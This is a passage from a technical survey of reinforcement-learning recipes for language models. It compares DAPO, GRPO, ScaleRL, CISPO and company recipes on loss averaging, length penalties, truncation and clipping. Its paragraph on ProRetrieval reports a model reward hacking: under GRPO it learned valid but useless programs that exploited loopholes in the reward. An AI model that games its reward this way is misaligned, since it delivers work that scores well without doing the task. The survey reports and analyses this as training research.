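The developers' own comparison of VAPO with DAPO also gives little reason to treat high entropy as a goal. VAPO's entropy fell below DAPO's late in training, while its responses grew longer and its final score was 10 points higher. The VAPO paper suggests that the lower entropy may have limited exploration but made training more stable. VAPO also adds a value model, so the comparison can't show which difference raised the score.

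*ProRetrieval* (2026) has the clearest case of DAPO staying stable after GRPO declined. It trained models to write short programs that combine several search methods. With a 4-billion-parameter model on an e-commerce task, GRPO peaked at 0.809 and DAPO at 0.808. DAPO's score then stayed stable, while GRPO's began to decline after step 550 and had dropped sharply by step 1,200, as the model found valid but useless programs that exploited loopholes in the reward. On an email task, both methods stayed stable, with DAPO scoring 0.909 and GRPO 0.906.

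The paper credits Clip-Higher and dynamic sampling for DAPO's stability. Its explanation of Clip-Higher is doubtful, because it claims that the asymmetric limits restrain positive updates, but a higher upper limit allows larger ones. Dynamic sampling could have helped by removing prompts on which every response earned the same reward, including those where every program used the same loophole. On the e-commerce task, GRPO's best checkpoint was at least as accurate as DAPO, so DAPO's advantage there was that nobody had to choose when to stop training.

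## Which of these changes did later training recipes keep?

Most later recipes kept the token-level loss, but they differ in how they handle responses that run too long. Three company reports describe recipes that build directly on DAPO: Mistral's *Magistral* (2025), *MiniMax-M1* (2025) and JetBrains's *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare design choices and combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL.

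| Recipe | Denominator of the loss | Responses that run too long | Length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral | Tokens in each prompt's group | Reward of 0 if the required format is incomplete | Soft, at most 0.1 |
| MiniMax-M1 | Tokens in each prompt's group | Early stop for repetitive text | DAPO's |
| ScaleRL | Tokens in each prompt's group | Forced ending | None |
| Mellum 2 | Tokens in the whole batch | Overlong filtering | Soft, falling to a fixed floor |

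The first three recipes use the denominator in DAPO's published formula. Mellum 2 uses the wider one in verl's code. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, also uses the wider one and says this is to avoid length bias.

These choices are weak evidence that the token-level loss works better. Mistral's published ablations cover batch size and advantage normalization, but not the averaging rule. JetBrains describes token-level averaging as standard in recent open systems. The Olmo team found reinforcement learning runs too expensive to test the full range of algorithmic choices. ScaleRL is the exception, because its developers compared averaging rules.

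### ScaleRL's comparison of averaging rules

Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with 16 responses to each of 48 prompts per update. A response could use up to 12,288 tokens for reasoning and 2,048 for the written solution. Every 100 steps, they measured accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection and fitted a curve to the results:

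$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the accuracy after C GPU-hours and $R_0$ is the accuracy at the start. A is the accuracy at which the curve flattens out, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For ScaleRL, the fit gave A = 0.61, B = 1.92 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 2,542. By that curve, the run makes 70% of its eventual gain in 4,000 GPU-hours and 97% in 16,000. The fit is meant to separate changes that raise A from changes that only help the run reach it sooner.

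They compared three averaging rules. The sample average is GRPO's, and the prompt average is DAPO's published formula. The token average pools all tokens in the batch, as verl's code does. The earlier example of two prompts in one mini-batch shows how they differ. The harder problem has responses of 2,000, 4,000, 4,000 and 10,000 tokens, and the easier one has four of 1,000 tokens:

| Rule | Batch weight of the 10,000-token response | Batch weight of each 1,000-token response |
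|---|---|---|
| Sample average | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Prompt average | 25% | 12.5% |
| Token average | 41.7% | 4.2% |

Khatri and colleagues adopted the prompt average because it had the highest estimated ceiling. Its ceiling may be higher because it gives long responses more weight than GRPO does, but limits how much a few of them can dominate the batch.

However, these first runs lasted only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and the fits left out roughly the first 1,500. The ceilings are therefore extrapolated from a short stretch of training. The baseline also became unstable beyond about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of responses reached the length cap.

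In a second, longer test, Khatri and colleagues started from the finished ScaleRL recipe, reverted one component at a time, and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. With the sample average in place of the prompt average, the ceiling stayed within 0.02 of the others, which is the margin of error they estimated from three repeats of the full recipe. They conclude that the averaging rule mainly affects how efficiently a run uses compute. This test did not include the token average, so it can't show whether DAPO's formula or verl's code is better.

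This agrees with the smaller comparisons by Huang and colleagues and by He and colleagues, where the choice of averaging rule usually changed accuracy by a few points at most. It is less consistent with VAPO's 7-point drop, although VAPO used a larger base model, a value model and a different test.

### Forced endings

ScaleRL controls length by interrupting the model's reasoning at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens. It inserts a message that time is up, followed by the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model then writes its solution from what it has worked out so far. The random placement is meant to help the model handle different reasoning budgets.

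The main advantage is that the checker has an answer to grade. Suppose the cap is 14,000 tokens and rewards are +1 and −1. The table compares two responses under each rule, using a 2,000-token buffer for the penalties:

| Rule | Correct, finished at 13,000 tokens | Still reasoning when the budget runs out |
|---|---|---|
| No length control beyond the cap | +1 | −1 |
| Overlong filtering | +1 | No direct contribution to the loss |
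| DAPO's soft punishment | +0.5 | −2 |
| Penalty on correct responses only | +0.5 | −1 |
| Forced ending | +1 | +1 or −1, depending on the answer |

Compared with the soft punishment, a forced ending more directly addresses the reward noise that DAPO describes as a problem. A nearly complete solution can still earn a positive reward, while a hopeless one usually gets −1. But the model can also earn +1 by guessing, and training then reinforces the unfinished reasoning before the guess. The method also puts little direct pressure on the model to stop on its own, since an interrupted response with the right answer earns as much as a short correct one.

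Khatri and colleagues tested the penalty in the fourth row as a replacement for interruptions, again for 16,000 GPU-hours. It uses DAPO's linear slope but doesn't penalize wrong responses. The replacement didn't improve performance, and any change in the ceiling was within the margin of error. So the experiment gives no reason to prefer the penalty, but it doesn't show that the penalty harms accuracy.

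That result is milder than the one in *JustRL*, where DAPO's penalty lowered accuracy. Normalization may explain part of the difference, because ScaleRL divides advantages by the whole batch's standard deviation, which keeps a small length penalty small.

Interruptions don't eliminate truncation, because a model may ignore the signal or write a solution that is too long. The 8-billion-parameter ScaleRL runs kept truncation below 5% for over 90% of training. In a run with a larger batch of 2,048 responses, truncation sometimes approached 7%, but training remained stable. Runs with 768 responses typically declined after truncation reached 10% to 15%, and didn't recover without intervention.

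Khatri and colleagues attribute the instability partly to the smaller effective batch left after truncated responses are removed. ScaleRL therefore seems to filter out responses that are still truncated despite its interruptions, although filtering isn't among the recipe's named components. The truncation rate at which instability appears is close to the 10% that verl's guide describes as too high. A rising rate may still be a symptom of instability rather than its cause, since a model that is losing coherence also produces more responses that run on until they are cut off.

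### Weaker and stronger soft penalties

Mistral kept DAPO's linear length penalty but reduced its maximum to 0.1. A well-formatted wrong answer earns 0.1 and a correct one earns 1.0, or 0.9 at the length cap, before a small bonus for using a consistent language. The maximum penalty is therefore about a ninth of the reward gap between right and wrong answers, compared with half in DAPO.

Mistral also divides advantages by the standard deviation of the mini-batch instead of the group. If all 16 responses to a problem are correct and one receives the full penalty, that response's reward is 0.094 below the group mean. An even mix of right and wrong answers in the mini-batch would give a standard deviation of 0.45, making the response's advantage about −0.21. Under GRPO's normalization it would be −3.87.

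In its ablation, Mistral found no significant difference in accuracy or length growth between normalizing advantages by group, by mini-batch or not at all. The extreme case may have been too rare in those runs to matter.

As responses got longer during training, Mistral also raised the length at which its penalty starts, from 16,000 tokens to 24,000 and then 32,000, so that responses could keep growing. The team used the penalty to signal the current cap to the model and had no fixed target length.

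JetBrains changed the formula in a less obvious way. DAPO subtracts the same amount from correct and wrong responses of equal length, so a correct one always stays 2 points ahead. In Mellum 2's version, the reward moves in a straight line from the checker's score at the start of the buffer to a fixed floor at the cap. If s is the score, f is the floor and x is the fraction of the buffer the response has used, the reward is

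$$R = (1-x)\,s + x f$$

At the cap, x = 1, and correct and wrong responses both receive the floor reward f. If correct responses score 1, wrong ones score 0, and f = 0, a correct response that ends halfway through the buffer receives 0.5, and one that ends at the cap receives 0. Mellum 2's rule therefore gives the model no incentive to be correct at the end of the buffer, whereas DAPO's rule still gives a large one. The report includes no test of the penalty or of its combination with filtering.

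For the version of Mellum 2 that answers without separate reasoning, JetBrains added a penalty that lowers the reward for a correct response as it uses more words such as "wait" and "hmm". Near the end of training, mathematics responses contained an average of 7.3 such words (0.75 per 1,000 characters) without the penalty and 0.6 (0.21 per 1,000 characters) with it. Dividing the counts by the rates suggests that responses shrank from roughly 9,700 characters to 2,900, although the penalty isn't based on length. JetBrains wanted this version to be brief, which is nearly the opposite of DAPO's goal.

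### Loops and unfinished reasoning

Developers also disagree about filtering. The DeepCoder team defended it, Skywork's team decided against it, and in the AceReason-Nemotron experiments it helped mainly at short caps. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), on reinforcement learning for coding models, describes a compromise filter that masks a response at the cap only if the answer isn't incorrect and the text isn't repetitive. It masks only a set proportion of the responses that qualify.

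More masking made responses grow faster and settle closer to the length cap, though masking 30% of the qualifying responses produced growth similar to masking all of them. The faster growth is again consistent with weaker pressure to finish. In the masked runs, accuracy rose quickly, then declined and settled. With more masking, accuracy reached its first peak sooner, but that peak was lower. The results suggest that a team should choose the proportion of responses to mask based on how long it plans to train.

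The repetition test compares the last 128 tokens with the 128 before them. If the comparison requires an exact match, it catches a loop only when the length of the repeated passage divides evenly into 128, so it would detect a repeated 64-token passage but miss a 100-token one.

MiniMax found simple text matching ineffective against varied repetition, so it used token probabilities instead. It stops generating a response once 3,000 consecutive tokens have each had a probability above 0.99. According to the *MiniMax-M1* report, this speeds up generation and protects against the large gradients that repetitive responses produced.

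A token with a probability near 1 has almost no gradient, but repeated tokens probably push the model in similar directions, so their effects can add up to those large gradients. If each repeated token contributes 1% as much as a very unlikely token, 3,000 of them contribute as much as 30 very unlikely tokens. Stopping the loop early also reduces the response's weight in the token-level loss.

### Replacing the clipping rule

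ScaleRL and MiniMax-M1 both kept DAPO's averaging but replaced its clipping with CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization), which MiniMax introduced. Under DAPO, a token from a correct response stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 28%. MiniMax found that this excluded many rare words that the model uses to reconsider its reasoning, such as "However" and "Wait". MiniMax made 16 updates per batch, and these words often stopped contributing after the first. Clip-Higher, DAPO's increase to the upper clipping limit, helped less than the team had hoped.

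CISPO instead keeps every token and limits only the size of its contribution:

$$J_{\text{CISPO}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \mathrm{sg}\big(\min(r_{i,t},\,\varepsilon_{\max})\big)\,\hat{A}_i \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t})$$

The symbol sg means that training treats the capped ratio as a constant. Suppose the probability of a rare token in a correct response has risen from 0.01 to 0.02. Its ratio is 2, so DAPO stops reinforcing it. CISPO with a cap of 4 still reinforces it, with its gradient weighted by 2. This matters for long responses because such tokens often begin a check of earlier work or a different approach.

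In MiniMax's comparison, which used DAPO's base model and training problems, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 accuracy in half as many steps. In ScaleRL's short runs, CISPO also had a much higher estimated performance ceiling than DAPO's loss. In the 16,000 GPU-hour runs the ceilings were similar, but CISPO used compute more efficiently, with an efficiency exponent of 2.01 compared with 1.77. Khatri and colleagues also found that changing DAPO's upper clipping limit changed its ceiling, while CISPO performed about the same with limits of 4, 5 and 8.

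They also tried GSPO, which computes one probability ratio for the whole response. The raw ratio is a product over all tokens, so it becomes extreme for long responses. GSPO therefore takes the root corresponding to the response's length:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i)}\right)^{1/T_i}, \qquad \nabla s_i = s_i\cdot\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})$$

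The factor $1/T_i$ in GSPO's gradient brings back GRPO's weighting, in which each token of a long response counts for less than a token of a short one. GSPO also clips whole responses, so a 10,000-token response contributes either all its tokens to the gradient or none. GSPO reached a ceiling close to CISPO's in the short runs, but several GSPO runs later diverged. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed this for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for a larger mixture-of-experts model.

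### What runs by default?

The rule a team uses may depend on its software's defaults as much as on a deliberate choice. verl and Hugging Face's TRL have both used a token-level average by default since later releases in 2025, so a run labelled "GRPO" in either library may already include this part of DAPO. TRL leaves overlong filtering off by default, and verl's DAPO recipe doesn't implement it.

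Swift makes each of DAPO's changes a separate option. According to its *DAPO* page, GRPO averages the loss within each response, and users select the token-level loss by changing the loss type. Filtering and the soft punishment for overlong responses have their own settings, and the page's suggested configuration turns both on.

Swift sets the penalty's upper end to the maximum output length unless the user chooses another value, which avoids one likely mistake. But it suggests a buffer of 4,096 tokens regardless of that maximum. If the maximum were 8,192 tokens, the penalty would cover the second half of the permitted length, rather than the last fifth as in DAPO.

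According to NVIDIA's guide to NeMo RL, users likewise enable the token-level loss, dynamic sampling and length penalty in the configuration. The DAPO example turns on the penalty but has no setting for filtering. It also rescales rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 1], so anyone who copies its penalty of 1 should copy the rescaling too.

### Runs labelled "DAPO"

These settings lead to noticeably different versions of DAPO:

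| Version | Truncated responses | Soft penalty | Upper clipping limit | Prompts with equal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO's best run | No filtering | Last 4,096 of 20,480 tokens | 0.28 | Replaced |
| Swift's suggested settings | Filtering | Last 4,096 tokens | 0.28 | Up to 3 rounds of resampling |
| NVIDIA's example | No filtering | Last 4,096 of 20,480 tokens | 0.28 | Up to 10 rounds of generation |
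| ScaleRL's DAPO baseline | Forced endings in the general setup | None listed | 0.26 | Dropped without replacement |

Khatri and colleagues changed how DAPO handles prompts whose responses all receive the same reward. They describe this as their only change, but their baseline also has a different upper clipping limit and makes eight updates per round instead of sixteen. They dropped the equal-reward prompts and sampled 1,280 responses per update to compensate, which left more than the 768 that ScaleRL used. Their finding that ScaleRL reaches a higher ceiling than DAPO therefore applies to this adapted version.

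Other research runs differ even more. The DAPO runs in the VL Norm paper had either a 2,048-token buffer or no length penalty, and *Scaling Up RL* used the name "DAPO" for a recipe with none of the length-related changes.
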